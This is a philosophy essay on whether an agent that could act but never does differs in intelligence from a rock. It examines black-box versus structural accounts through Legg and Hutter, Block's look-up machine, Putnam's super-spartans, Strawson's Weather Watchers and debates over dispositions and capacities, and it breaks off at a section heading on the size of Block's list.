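# Can behaviour alone tell a capable but inactive agent from a rock?

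## An agent that could act and never does

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have not agreed on a definition of intelligence, and part of the disagreement is about whether a system's behaviour alone determines if it is intelligent. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define a machine's intelligence by how well it does across a wide range of environments, and they deliberately leave out its inner workings. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) argues that two systems could match in all their actual and possible behaviour, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all, because of how they work inside. The dispute makes little practical difference for most systems, since those that act well in many situations tend to have complex inner workings. It matters a good deal for an agent that could act well but never acts, because from outside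 it looks like a rock.

In a thought experiment, two sealed boxes sit on a bench. Each has a window, a hatch, left and right buttons on the inner wall, and a meter outside that counts presses. Once a minute, an experimenter shines a red or green light through the window. Each colour has one correct button, and the experimenter drops a token through the hatch after a correct press. One box holds an agent that could work out the rule in a few tries, and the other holds a rock. After a thousand lights, both meters read zero.

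People easily confuse what would make it true that the first box holds something intelligent and the second does not with how an observer could find that out. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, notes that behaviourist views such as B. F. Skinner's often grew out of the thought that nobody can access inner processes. But even if observers cannot access them, it does not follow that these processes make no difference to what is in the box. Block makes the same distinction, saying that we normally judge a system's intelligence by its inputs and outputs, but that our ordinary concept of intelligence allows for these to mislead us.

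### Records and policies

Both questions need a precise notion of "the same behaviour", and Legg and Hutter take theirs from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward. An *agent* sends *actions* to its *environment*, which sends back *observations* and a *reward*, a number that measures how good the agent's situation is. Here the agent is whatever sits in the box, and the experimenter, lights and tokens make up the environment. The observation is the colour, the reward is 1 for a token and 0 for none, and the possible actions are left, right and nothing. In this framework the agent and environment take turns, and each must send a symbol at every turn, so "nothing" has to count as an action. Even a rock is therefore an agent, in a very minimal sense.

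A *history* is everything that has passed between a system and its environment so far, written $o_1r_1a_1o_2r_2\dots$ for observations, rewards and actions in order. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each of the system's actions after every possible history. Legg and Hutter write it $\pi$, so $\pi(a_2 \mid o_1r_1a_1o_2r_2)$ is the probability of the action $a_2$ after the history $o_1r_1a_1o_2r_2$. A good policy for the box might be to press left at the first light of each colour, then keep to left for that colour if a token drops and switch to right if it doesn't. The rock's policy gives "nothing" probability 1 after every history.

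Most of a policy concerns things that never happen. At each turn there are four possible pairs of colour and reward, and three possible actions. So 4 histories can come before the first action, 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 before the second and 576 before the third, for a total of 628. A run of three turns passes through only three of them, and its record doesn't show what the box would have done at the other 625. Different lights or tokens would have been enough to reach 81 of those. The other 544 each include at least one press, so a box that never presses will never reach them, whatever the experimenter does.

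A *black-box account* holds that intelligence depends only on a system's policy, so two systems with the same policy are equally intelligent. This is more generous than judging a system by its record, and critics of behavioural accounts sometimes miss the difference. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system has agency. Their first example is a poker player who plays best but loses through bad luck, and who would probably have won with other cards. This is a fair objection to judging by results, but it doesn't count against the black-box account, because the player's policy already includes what the player would do with other cards.

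A black-box account doesn't make it easy to tell the agent from the rock. Suppose the agent in the first box presses nothing until it has seen one particular run of forty colours. There are $2^{40}$ such runs, about 1.1 trillion, so an experimenter who doesn't know which one matters has almost no chance of finding it. The agent's policy still differs from the rock's, and the quickest way to learn this may be to open the box and study the wiring. Even someone who thinks that only behaviour counts can therefore have a good reason to look inside.

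Attributing desires to the contents of the box does not by itself distinguish an agent from a rock. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can describe any system with outputs as pursuing a goal. A rock, for instance, can be given the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the similar example of a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to stay there. This description predicts the lectern's behaviour perfectly, but Dennett objects that it adds nothing, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. An account of the silent agent's desires also adds nothing if it only has to explain a thousand zeros. It becomes useful when it predicts a press under some light that the experimenter has not yet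 shown, and whether there is any such press to predict depends on the way in which the agent is inactive.

### Three ways of doing nothing

A system is *inactive so far* if it has not acted yet but would act if its inputs were different. The agent that waits for its forty colours is one example, and a night watchman on a quiet shift is another.

A system is *inactive under all inputs* if its policy is to do nothing after every history, though a change inside it would make it act well. For example, the agent in the box might have everything it needs to learn the rule and collect tokens, but also an internal switch set to "never press" that no light or token can move. If a technician opened the box and flipped the switch, the agent would begin to earn tokens within a few minutes. A technician could not get the rock to earn tokens without replacing it with something else.

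A system is *cut off from its outputs* if it works internally but has no functioning means of acting, like a paralysed person. In the box, the agent chooses the left button, but the cable to its arm is broken.

| Kind of inactivity | What happens in the box | Its policy beside the rock's |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive so far | The agent would press after some run of lights that has not come | Different |
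| Inactive under all inputs | No lights or tokens would lead the agent to press | Identical |
| Cut off from its outputs | The agent picks a button and its arm does not move | Identical if the agent's boundary takes in the arm; different if the boundary stops at the controller and its signals count as the actions |

Real cases can be harder to sort. Block mentions a machine whose programming makes it believe that acting intelligently is not in its interest. If some argument or evidence would change that belief, then the machine would act after some possible history. It is only inactive so far and belongs in the first row, along with most stubborn people. It belongs in the second row only if nothing that could ever reach it through the window would change its mind.

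The third row depends on where someone draws the line between the agent and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues hold that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference, and that this line is the first part of the frame. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick that may count as part of the person or as part of the outside world. Kagan and colleagues reject the general thesis because, they argue, it makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system. They hold that a brain has no less capacity for agency just because its body cannot carry out what the brain intends.

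For the paralysed agent, this disagreement seems milder than it sounds. Once we specify whether the arm is inside or outside the agent's boundary, there is one answer to what the policy is, and both sides can accept it. Abel and colleagues themselves allow that choosing a boundary may just be choosing which system to talk about, though they also make the bigger claim that the other parts of the frame are arbitrary too. How to find out about a person in this condition is a separate question. In *Intelligent Behaviour*, Coelho Mollo (2022) characterises intelligence by what systems visibly do, but concedes that for someone with locked-in syndrome we have to rely on other evidence, such as whether the person belongs to a kind that typically behaves intelligently.

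### The two positions

David Poole and Alan Mackworth state the black-box account bluntly in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. They write that "acting intelligently is being intelligent" and that there is no such thing as fake intelligence. Legg and Hutter favour this account because a definition that ignores internal workings is simpler and more general, and because how well something works is what matters in practice.

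A definition of intelligence that mentions inner workings could also be chauvinistic, because people tend to treat whatever humans happen to do as the standard. Coelho Mollo therefore asks that a notion of intelligence favour no particular species, origin (evolved or designed) or kind of mechanism, and he concludes that a purely behavioural characterisation meets those demands best. But he offers it as a working tool for the sciences and expects it to fail in odd cases, so he is not really answering what makes a system intelligent.

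On a *structural account*, intelligence also depends on the inner workings that produce the policy. Such an account need not be chauvinist. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychology turns out to work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be absurd to call them unintelligent. He claims only that some kinds of processing disqualify a system, such as looking up replies that its programmers wrote in advance.

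One reason to want a structural account of intelligence is to explain why a system succeeds. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) objects that behavioural definitions leave out what kind of inner organisation makes a success intelligent rather than accidental. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) grants that outsiders can perceive intelligence only through behaviour, but asks how the general factor behind IQ scores would help anyone survive on a desert island. A list of what a system does after each history, however long, does not answer that question.

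The other motive is prediction. A policy covers every change that inputs can bring about in a system, learning included. It does not cover the technician with the box open, or a blow, a drug or a worn part. Anyone who has to decide whether to leave the first box unattended would like to know that one switch stands between it and competent action, and the policy, being the same as the rock's, does not contain that information. (Block's word for what a system would do if certain inner conditions also held is "capacity".)

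None of this forces a defender of the black-box account to abandon it. A box that will never press a button, whatever anyone shines into it, is currently as useful as a rock, and Legg and Hutter wanted to measure how well things work. The defender can add that after the technician's visit the box is a different system with a different and far better policy. This reply is consistent, but it implies that flipping one switch creates all of the agent's intelligence, even though everything the agent uses to learn the rule was there the day before. People will differ over how much that should bother them.

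Some of the disagreement may be about what "intelligent" means. Block says he uses the word to mean something like having thought or reason at all, whereas Legg and Hutter want to measure a quantity that comes in degrees. An agent with its switch set to "never press" could have thought in Block's sense and score the same as a rock on Legg and Hutter's scale, without contradiction. This doesn't resolve the whole dispute, because the textbook claims that external behaviour *defines* intelligence.

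Whether the agent in the box is capable is a separate question from whether it is conscious or has goals of its own. Legg and Hutter set consciousness aside except where it would affect measurable performance. In their framework, the environment's rule for giving reward sets the goal, and an agent might be able to meet that goal without caring about tokens at all.

Good test cases for the dispute are scarcer than one might expect, because they must keep the policy fixed while the internal mechanism varies. Kagan and colleagues say that systems with the same outward behaviour can differ greatly in mechanism, but they cite agents whose behaviour differs. These agents seek out as wide a range of actions and states as they can, and they match reward-maximising agents in performance while behaving in far more varied ways. The two kinds of agent therefore have different policies, and a black-box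 account can distinguish them. An agent that is inactive under all inputs has the same policy as a rock by definition, so any difference in intelligence between the two would have to be internal.

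## Thought experiments about abilities that never show

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that words such as "clever", "know" and "believe" name dispositions, which are facts about what a person would do in various circumstances, rather than hidden events that cause behaviour. He compared these dispositions to the brittleness of glass. When a stone breaks a window, the stone is the cause. Adding that the glass was brittle relates this breakage to how glass generally behaves, without naming a further cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, Ryle thought that explaining an action by a motive works in the same way. Cleverness differs from brittleness only in that it can show in a great many ways, while brittleness shows only in breaking.

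A glass that nobody ever strikes is still brittle, so Ryle's view easily accounts for an agent that has been inactive so far. The agent that waits for its one run of forty colours is disposed to press after that run, whether or not the run ever comes. Ryle also denied that having a disposition consists in being in some particular inner state, so his view differs from structural accounts of intelligence. Block quotes him as saying that when we judge a performance intelligent, we are inquiring into "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents" rather than causes. "Capacities" fits awkwardly on that list, because it seems possible to have a capacity without being disposed to use it.

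### Super-spartans and X-worlders

Logical behaviourists held a stricter view than Ryle's. They thought that all statements about mental events could be translated into statements about actual or potential behaviour, much as some logicians had translated statements about numbers into statements about sets. Carl Hempel took "Paul has a toothache" to abbreviate a list of facts, including that Paul weeps and says "I have a toothache" when asked what is wrong. By the early 1960s few philosophers still believed in a full translation, but many thought that the meaning of a word like "pain" guaranteed some link with behaviour, if only that people in pain normally wince or cry out. Hilary Putnam argued against even this weaker claim in *Brains and Behaviour*, which he read at a conference in December 1961.

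Putnam himself suggests that "pain" works rather like the name of a disease. Doctors used to identify polio by its symptoms. After they discovered the virus, they said that some patients with all the symptoms did not have polio, and they could equally have discovered that someone with none of the textbook symptoms did have it. In Putnam's view, "polio" had always meant the disease normally responsible for those symptoms, so the doctors had not changed the word's meaning. Similarly, pain is what normally causes wincing and groaning, and a cause can be present without its usual effects.

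Putnam imagines a community of *super-spartans*. The adults have trained for years to suppress every involuntary sign of pain, and they never wince, scream, sweat or clench their fists. They dislike pain as much as anyone does, and hiding it takes great willpower, but they do so for ideological reasons they consider important. They may admit to being in agony, but always in a pleasant voice.

A behaviourist might answer that their children still cry, and that this entitles us to talk about pain in the species. So Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born already knowing the language, the multiplication table and the community's belief that pain should not be shown. Then he supposes that we convert one adult to our view. The convert begins to groan as we do, and reports that his pains are no worse than before. A behaviourist could take this as proof that the whole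 species feels pain. But that would imply that if this one man had never lived, it would have been improper to say that any of the others felt pain, which Putnam finds absurd.

Super-spartans still talk about pain, which some behaviourists regarded as the most characteristic pain behaviour. Putnam therefore adds the *X-worlders*, who have been super-spartans for so long that they have begun to suppress the talk as well. An X-worlder may think that he is about to scream and disgrace his family, while pretending not to know what "pain" means. If this story contains no hidden contradiction, the fact that someone is in pain implies nothing about how they behave, not even how they would normally or probably behave.

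How strongly the story counts against a black-box account depends on whether anything could make an X-worlder admit to pain, which Putnam leaves open. If we converted the super-spartan by arguing with him, his policy already included groaning after those conversations. An X-worlder whom some sermon could move is likewise only inactive so far, and his policy differs from that of someone who feels nothing. To get two creatures with the same policy and different pains, one has to add that no argument or bribe would ever make the X-worlder admit to his. Putnam doesn't need this assumption for his own argument, which is about what the word "pain" means, but anyone who uses his creatures in the dispute about policies does.

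### Testing the story with brain waves

The standard objection from logical behaviourists was that if nobody could distinguish X-worlders from people who really have no idea what pain is, the claim that X-worlders are in pain is untestable and therefore in some sense absurd. Putnam doubts that untestable claims are always absurd, but he prefers to reply that this one is testable. He stipulated only that nobody could distinguish the two groups by their overt behaviour, so scientists could still examine their brains.

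Putnam starts with a reply that he admits is too simple. Suppose instruments record a characteristic spike in human brains whenever people are in pain, and the same spike in X-worlders. The behaviourist can say that this correlation holds for normal humans, and that there is every reason to think X-worlders are not normal. Putnam then imagines richer evidence. Scientists discover *V-waves* coming from human brains, find a fairly simple scheme for decoding them into English, and verify that the decoded sentences match what people are thinking. The same scheme turns an X-worlder's V-waves into coherent sentences about pain. Almost anything could cause a spike, but it is hard to see what could cause a stream of coherent English apart from somebody thinking it. Putnam compares this with the discovery of cadmium in the sun, which astronomers inferred from lines in the spectrum of sunlight. Nobody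 thought they had to heat cadmium on the sun first.

A behaviourist could still suggest that X-worlders are producing misleading V-waves for fun. Putnam concedes that this might be plausible if their brains were quite unlike ours. If their brains are like ours, the behaviourist has to assume a second, unknown way of producing the waves, even though the ordinary one fits all the data. Putnam says scientists have to rule out reasonable alternatives, but not every ridiculous theory.

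Putnam then supposes that scientists also find *W-waves*, which come from the brains of X-worlders but not from those of humans, and which decode just as easily. They read as gloating that the Earthlings trust the V-waves and have not realised that the X-worlders are only pretending to conceal pains they don't have. He says we would then doubt whether the same links between brain and mind hold for humans and X-worlders, and might even decide that X-worlders don't think with their brains alone. He uses this to show that "same brain state, same pain" is an ordinary hypothesis, which evidence could overturn. He treats as certain only the much weaker claim that anyone who is in the same state as a person in pain *in all relevant respects* is in pain. He also advises against postulating unknown relevant respects without a reason. Scientists would still have to find out which respects are relevant,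 and a later discovery could always change their answer.

Putnam's example is about pain, and only part of it applies to intelligence. X-worlders hide only a feeling, and their behaviour still shows that they are intelligent. But the comparison with diseases does apply, and so does the idea that something in a creature's own mind can stop a mental state from showing, so a person could hide cleverness much as an X-worlder hides pain.

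The brain-wave test seems, if anything, more reliable for intelligence. A decoded sentence about pain is a kind of testimony, which can be false, and that is why the W-waves cause so much trouble. They cause much less trouble for the claim that X-worlders can think, because a boast about fooling the Earthlings is as good a sign of thought as the complaint that it contradicts. (It would be a poor sign if someone else had written all the sentences in advance, which is the worry behind Block's look-up machine.)

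### Creatures that cannot act

Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) describes the *Weather Watchers*, intelligent beings rooted to the surface of their planet who take a profound interest in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs, emotions and desires. Unlike X-worlders, who could scream but choose not to, they lack the physiology for any behaviour and are not even disposed to behave. A Weather Watcher that longs for sunshine would do nothing about it under any circumstances.

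The Weather Watchers story is aimed at the theory that dispositions to act are the only essential feature of a desire, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely held theory of desire. On this theory, if Nora desires tea, it is because she is disposed to get herself some. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker defend a theory of this kind. Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), a philosophy blog post, mentions the Weather Watchers as a counterexample that seems to have particularly bothered them.

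People can also want something without acting to bring it about. Neil Roughley's *Wanting and Affect* describes a mother who wants her child to apologise without any prompting from her, so her staying out of it is part of what she wants. Tony Milligan's *Whimsical Desires* (2007) describes a man who wants his friend's theory about a substance on a distant planet to be true, purely for the friend's sake. He has no idea how anyone could make it true, and he isn't disposed to try. Unlike the Weather Watchers, who never act, the mother and the friend do plenty of other things.

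Weather Watchers are a more extreme case than a paralysed person. If a person is paralysed, we can draw the agent's boundary inside the body and count the signals to the muscles as actions. Weather Watchers have no muscles and presumably send no such signals, so their policy matches a rock's wherever we draw the boundary. To enable them to act, someone would have to build them limbs and nerves, and probably a mechanism to connect wanting with doing.

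One might doubt that such creatures are possible, because something that has never moved or reached for anything might not be able to understand that one cloud is further away than another. Strawson considers this kind of argument, which is based on the conditions for having a concept of space, as well as arguments based on the conditions for language and the nature of desire.

Another doubt is whether scientists could decode a Weather Watcher's thoughts reliably. Putnam's scientists trusted their decoding scheme because they could check it against people whose thoughts they could learn in other ways. No Weather Watcher has ever confirmed a decoded thought, and if its brain is unlike a human one, there is no reason to expect a scheme for human brains to work on it. Scientists might still find inner states that track the clouds and predict how they will change. That would be decent evidence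 that something inside the Weather Watcher is modelling the weather, but weaker evidence that it hopes for sun.

Roughley accepts that wanting is not at bottom a disposition to act, but he objects to Strawson's alternative, which ties desire closely to pleasure and displeasure. Roughley thinks Strawson generalises from the human case despite warning against doing so. If we can imagine creatures that want things without being moved to act, he argues, we can also imagine creatures that want things without enjoying them. Office cleaners, for example, can want to empty the bin because their boss told them to, without looking forward to it. Roughley therefore imagines *Disaffected Weather Watchers*, who have no disposition to act and have also lost all good and bad feelings. They still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them. For Roughley, that is the core of wanting, an attitude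 one could express as "Let it be the case that it rains." The one capacity they cannot lose is belief, because a creature can't want something to be so without some conception of things being so.

The creature then has only beliefs and standards. Someone with a structural account of intelligence may welcome this. But as the creature loses its feelings and actions, the example depends more and more on simply stipulating that it has the beliefs, and neither Strawson nor Roughley describes any mechanism that would make that true.

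A follower of Ryle could also accept the Weather Watchers. Owens (2014) argues that everyday talk about minds describes all of a person's dispositions, including dispositions to feel and think as well as to behave. A Weather Watcher has many dispositions to feel and think, such as a disposition to feel pleased when the rain stops. But a policy covers only inputs and outward actions, so this version of Ryle's view is no longer a black-box account.

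Intelligence is something of a side issue for Strawson. He defines a mental being as one that is capable of experience, so a chess computer without experience does not qualify, however well it plays. A thing can also have an ability without anything in it that resembles intelligence. One of his machines sorts discs from squares because it has a round hole and a square hole, and each shape falls through only the hole that fits it. The Weather Watchers seem to have something that resembles intelligence, even though they are unable to do anything.

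### From dispositions to capacities

Block applies these arguments to intelligence directly. He first gives the best behaviourist definition he can, on which intelligence is the disposition to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say, including questions that nobody happens to ask. He then argues that intelligence does not require this disposition. A machine could be intelligent and yet give stupid answers, or none, if its programmers had made it believe that acting intelligently was not in its interest. People with total paralysis and brains in vats also lack the disposition, though for different reasons.

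The example relies on a point that Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach made in 1957, that what a desire leads someone to do depends on what else they believe and want. A person who wants an ice cream will take the one on offer if they know that it is ice cream and don't mind owing somebody a favour. Block says that intelligent behaviour, in the same way, normally comes from intelligence together with ordinary preferences. An agent with odd enough preferences would still be intelligent but would not behave intelligently.

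Block notices that people can hide pain, fake pain and play dumb, but that perfectly faking intelligence would seem to require intelligence. The examples therefore leave open whether the right disposition might be *sufficient* for intelligence, and he needs his look-up machine to argue that it isn't.

A behaviourist could deal with the examples, he suggests, by changing the word "disposition" to "capacity". As a first approximation, one can specify a disposition with a list of conditionals that mention only inputs, $i$, and outputs, $o$:

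- If $i_1$ obtains, the system emits $o_1$.
- If $i_2$ obtains, the system emits $o_2$, and so on.

To specify a capacity, one also mentions inner states, $s$:

- If $s_a$ and $i_a$ obtain, the system emits $o_a$.
- If $s_b$ and $i_b$ obtain, the system emits $o_b$, and so on.

For the agent whose switch is set to "never press" (the locked agent), every line of the input-only list ends in "nothing", as it does for the rock. The list with inner states also has lines in which the agent acts. For example, if the switch is on, the light is red and pressing left has earned a token under red before, the agent presses left. For a person with paralysis, the inner states would include working muscles. For Block's reluctant machine, they would include a belief that acting intelligently was in its interest. For a simpler machine, an intact fuse might be enough.

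Block expects readers to object that a definition that mentions inner states concedes too much to count as behaviourist. He doesn't mind, because he means to refute the improved definition anyway. He also thinks the concession is smaller than it looks, since a behaviourist could describe the inner states in physiological terms, without words like "belief", and could leave the descriptions rather vague.

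The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is stricter about this. It lets a behaviourist say that wanting to move means being disposed to move *if able*, because physiologists can describe a severed spinal cord without mentioning the mind. It argues that they could not do the same for an effort of will made for ideological reasons, so X-worlders remain a counterexample. Whether Block's reluctant machine is one too depends on how its unhelpful belief is stored. If its programmers put the belief in one known memory cell, an engineer could specify the required change by pointing to that cell. A human being's belief about their own interests is unlikely to sit in one place, so it would be much harder to say which physical change amounts to dropping it.

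Behaviourists disagreed about inner states. Skinner excluded both physiological processes and conscious experiences from psychology, whereas Clark Hull wrote laws in which a response depends on both the stimulus and inner variables such as drive and habit strength. Hull's laws have much the same form as Block's list for capacities.

The answer is clearer if one asks about the black-box account rather than the label "behaviourism". The locked agent and the rock have the same policy but very different capacities, so anyone who defines intelligence by capacity has given up the black-box account, even if they use physiological terms.

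Block thinks some capacities are beyond any behaviourist's reach. Linguists sometimes say that people have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, if one ignores boredom, distraction, limited memory and death. To make this precise, one has to suppose that the language mechanism stays the same while someone gives it unlimited memory and a steady wish to respond sensibly. That supposition divides the mind into parts, and Block adds that the division might be false, because memory could be inseparable from the mechanisms that process language. The same difficulty affects any claim about what a silent agent would do "if only it were motivated". The supposition is clear for the agent in the box, because a separate switch controls whether it presses. But an animal's motivation may be so mixed up with its perception and learning that one couldn't change it without changing them too.

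### Would it act if it tried?

Philosophers who write about free will have long debated what it is to be able to do something. According to one traditional proposal, a person can do whatever they would do if they tried, or if they chose to. This is a capacity in Block's sense, with trying as the inner state in every case. The proposal gives the plausible result that the reluctant machine can talk sensibly, because it would do so if it tried.

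Keith Lehrer gave a well-known counterexample in 1968. Someone offers a bowl of small red sweets to a man with a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, since there is nothing wrong with his hand. But he is unable to choose to, so it seems that he can't take one, even though the conditional is true of him. The locked agent could be in the same position if the switch works by preventing the agent from ever trying to press. The agent would press if it tried, but it still seems wrong to say that it is able to press.

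A common response is to distinguish general from specific ability. A pianist asleep on a long flight still has the general ability to play the piano, but she lacks the specific ability to play now, which would require being awake and having a piano in front of her. The man with the aversion can pick up small objects in general but not these ones. The locked agent has the general ability to learn the rule and earn tokens, but not the specific ability while the switch stays where it is. Block's capacities are close to general abilities, so Lehrer's example is a weak objection to them. Some people who disagree about the locked agent also seem to have different abilities in mind. Someone who calls it useless may mean that it lacks the specific ability to earn tokens, while someone who calls it intelligent may mean that it has the general one.

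With the rock, the conditional fails for another reason. Nothing that happens in a rock would count as trying, so it is hard to make sense of what a rock would do if it tried. If we imagine the rock with a motor and a mind, the conditional is about that imagined thing rather than the actual rock.

Conditionals have problems even with objects much simpler than agents. Mark Johnston pointed out that a fragile glass remains fragile when someone packs it so carefully that it would survive a fall. The packing *masks* the fragility. C. B. Martin (1994) described a device he called an electro-fink, which senses when a conductor touches a dead wire and instantly makes the wire live. Current would flow if a conductor touched the dead wire, but the wire is not live until one does. If the device works in reverse, it makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it, so a test would never show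 that the wire was live. Philosophers call a disposition *finkish* if testing it would remove it.

An engineer could build all of these into the boxes. A clear plate over the buttons would mask the agent's ability, as the packing masks the glass's fragility. A sensor could wipe the agent's memory of the rule whenever a light came on and restore it when the light went off, so no sequence of lights would reveal what the agent knows between trials. In the other box, a device could swap the rock for a trained agent at the start of each trial and swap it back afterwards. That box would collect tokens every minute, even though the rock had learned nothing.

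David Lewis proposed a repair in 1997. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property, such as a pattern of weak bonds, that would combine with a blow to break it *if the glass kept the property for long enough*. This deals with finks, because we imagine the blow without letting the device add or remove the property partway through. It does not deal with packing, which prevents the break without changing the bonds. If Lewis is right that fragility depends on an inner property, then a list of what would happen to a wine glass after each blow does not settle whether it is fragile, so it would be surprising if such a list settled everything about an agent.

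Unlike packing, which is outside the glass, the "never press" switch is inside the agent. Sungho Choi has argued that nothing inside an object can make its dispositions finkish, because an object with such a thing built in lacks the disposition. Randolph Clarke has argued that something inside an object can make its dispositions finkish. If Choi's reasoning also applies to built-in masks such as the switch, the locked agent is not disposed to learn the rule and earn tokens, which agrees with how Block uses the word "disposition". The agent could still have the capacity, depending on which inner changes one is allowed to suppose.

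### Which inner changes count

If we allow any inner change, then everything has every capacity. Someone could extract the silicon from the rock, make chips from it and install a program that learns the rule. By that standard, the rock and the locked agent would both press the correct button in some inner state and with some sequence of lights.

Block deals with this in a footnote. If having a capacity meant only that it was possible for the person to do the thing, Jimmy Carter would have had the capacity to bear children, since in some possible world surgeons have given him a womb. Block replies that Carter *might have had* this capacity but doesn't. This seems right, but it doesn't tell us how to separate actual capacities from merely possible ones. He thinks that when we attribute a capacity, we have a quite vague idea of the inner and outer conditions involved, but that the idea can't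 be completely vague, or Carter would again count as having the capacity to bear children.

Milligan takes from Strawson the more definite rule that the conditions that trigger a thing's dispositions cannot include turning that thing into an agent. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, but a pile of the chemicals that make up his body is not, even though it would applaud if someone first organised it in the right way. The rule excludes the rebuilt rock for the same reason. But only someone who already knows which things are agents can apply it. This is not a problem in a discussion of desire, where everyone agrees that a pile of chemicals wants nothing. In a dispute about whether the locked agent is any more intelligent than a rock, however, using the rule comes close to assuming the answer.

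Another of Strawson's ideas avoids this problem. He says that a being capable of experience must be capable of it now, meaning that it must currently have all the necessary equipment, whatever that is. An engineer could look inside a box for this equipment before deciding whether to call the contents an agent. The idea also gives sensible results for the Weather Watchers, which have the equipment for thinking about the weather but none for doing anything about it.

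Milligan thinks Strawson's rule about agents still allows too much. He would also exclude changes in what an agent believes is desirable, and in which acts it believes would bring about what it desires. Otherwise, he says, we could credit Gandhi with a disposition to mass murder only slightly different from Jack the Ripper's, because Gandhi would have tried to kill people if he had come to think it desirable. We attribute dispositions partly to keep track of how people's characters differ, and that attribution would not help us do so. Milligan counts anyone who would *try* to act as disposed to act, so he separates two cases that Block groups together. A person with paralysis is disposed to act, but Block's reluctant machine is not, since it would first have to change its mind about what is desirable.

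This rule is reasonable for dispositions, and Block agrees that the machine lacks the disposition, but it would be too strict for capacities. Gandhi presumably had the capacity to kill, in the ordinary sense that he was physically able to and knew how, and people admire him partly because he would not have used it. A machine that has everything it needs for intelligent conversation, but thinks it best to keep quiet, seems to have the capacity for it in the same sense.

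One could say instead that the reluctant machine has a disposition to *acquire* a disposition. According to Milligan, Smith (1998) treats this distinction as a quibble in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*. Milligan replies that it matters in ethics, where someone with a disreputable disposition is corrupt, while someone disposed to acquire one is at worst morally weak. The distinction does not help much with the boxes, because the locked agent would acquire the disposition to press if a technician flipped the switch, and the rock would too if a factory turned it into a computer.

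The obvious difference is that the technician has to supply much less than the factory. Lewis's repair suggests making this more exact by asking which properties would cause the thing to succeed if it began to earn tokens, and whether it has those properties now. The locked agent already has the parts that would store the colours, connect them with tokens and select a button, and the technician adds nothing to them. The factory would have to make all of those parts for the rock. On this test, a thing has a capacity to the extent that what it already contains would explain its later success. The test allows for degrees, which seems right for half-built machines, but it requires someone to look inside the thing and understand what they find.

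A defender of the black-box account could try to get the same result without looking inside by counting the technician's screwdriver as an input, but would again have to say where adjusting a thing stops and replacing it begins. With the screwdriver as an input, the locked agent would press after some possible history, so its policy would no longer match the rock's. But everything the factory does to the rock could then count as an input too.

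Some cases are hard for any of these proposals. Suppose someone has removed the chip in which the agent would store the colours and left it on the floor of the box. If a capacity requires all the equipment to be in place, the agent has lost its capacity to learn the rule. If a capacity depends on how much of the later success the existing parts would explain, the agent still has most of it. If the question is about the box rather than the agent, nothing is missing, because the chip is still inside the box.

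## Block's look-up machine and whether behaviour is enough

Block's look-up machine produces all the right behaviour with almost no internal workings, the opposite of an agent that may have all the workings it needs but never acts. Block starts with conversations short enough to type in an hour, so the number of possible strings of sentences is finite. He imagines a large, clever and very well-funded team listing every string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always says something sensible. To give the replies a consistent personality, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew sat her at a teletype and asked her silly questions.

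The machine stores this list on tape and searches it. Three of the strings might be:

| | First sentence | Second sentence | Third sentence | Fourth sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String 1 | Do you like tea? | Only if someone else makes it. | Who made it today? | My nephew, and it was dreadful. |
| String 2 | Do you like tea? | Only if someone else makes it. | Why? | I always let it stew. |
| String 3 | Do you like tea? | No, I prefer coffee. | Why? | Tea sends me to sleep. |

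When the interrogator types "Do you like tea?", the machine finds every string that begins with that sentence. It picks one at random, say string 1, and types its second sentence. If the interrogator then types "Why?", the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences. Only string 2 does, so the machine types "I always let it stew." It continues until the hour is up. In another version, the programmers arrange the sentences as a tree with a single reply at each point, and the machine follows the branches.

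Block thinks the machine is about as intelligent as a toaster, and that any wit in its replies, such as a good pun, belongs to the programmers. He compares it with a two-way radio, which also gives out sensible replies that someone else thought up. Unlike the radio, the machine doesn't need that person to hear the question first, so it has the capacity to reply sensibly. Block can therefore use it against the behaviourist definition based on capacities as well as the one based on dispositions.

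Chatbots that fool people are much less of a problem for a black-box account than Block's machine, which no question would expose within the hour. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist, mostly by spotting words such as "father" and asking about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But anyone who set out to test the program could soon expose it, so its policy was nothing like a psychiatrist's.

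Block argues that a look-up machine could control a robot's movements as well as type replies. One could round off everything that reaches a person's senses, finely enough to make no difference to their mind or behaviour. There would then be finitely many sequences of sensations in any given period, and programmers could list a reaction to each. The robot would look up its movements in this list and still act as sensibly as a person in every situation.

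Block admits that he hasn't shown quite what he promised, because a machine that always replies sensibly need not reply as any real person would. He thinks it would make no essential difference if the programmers used a scientific theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. The machine also runs out of entries after an hour, while Aunt Bertha can keep talking and a policy covers histories of every length. The obvious fix is a list long enough to outlast her.

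### How big the list would be

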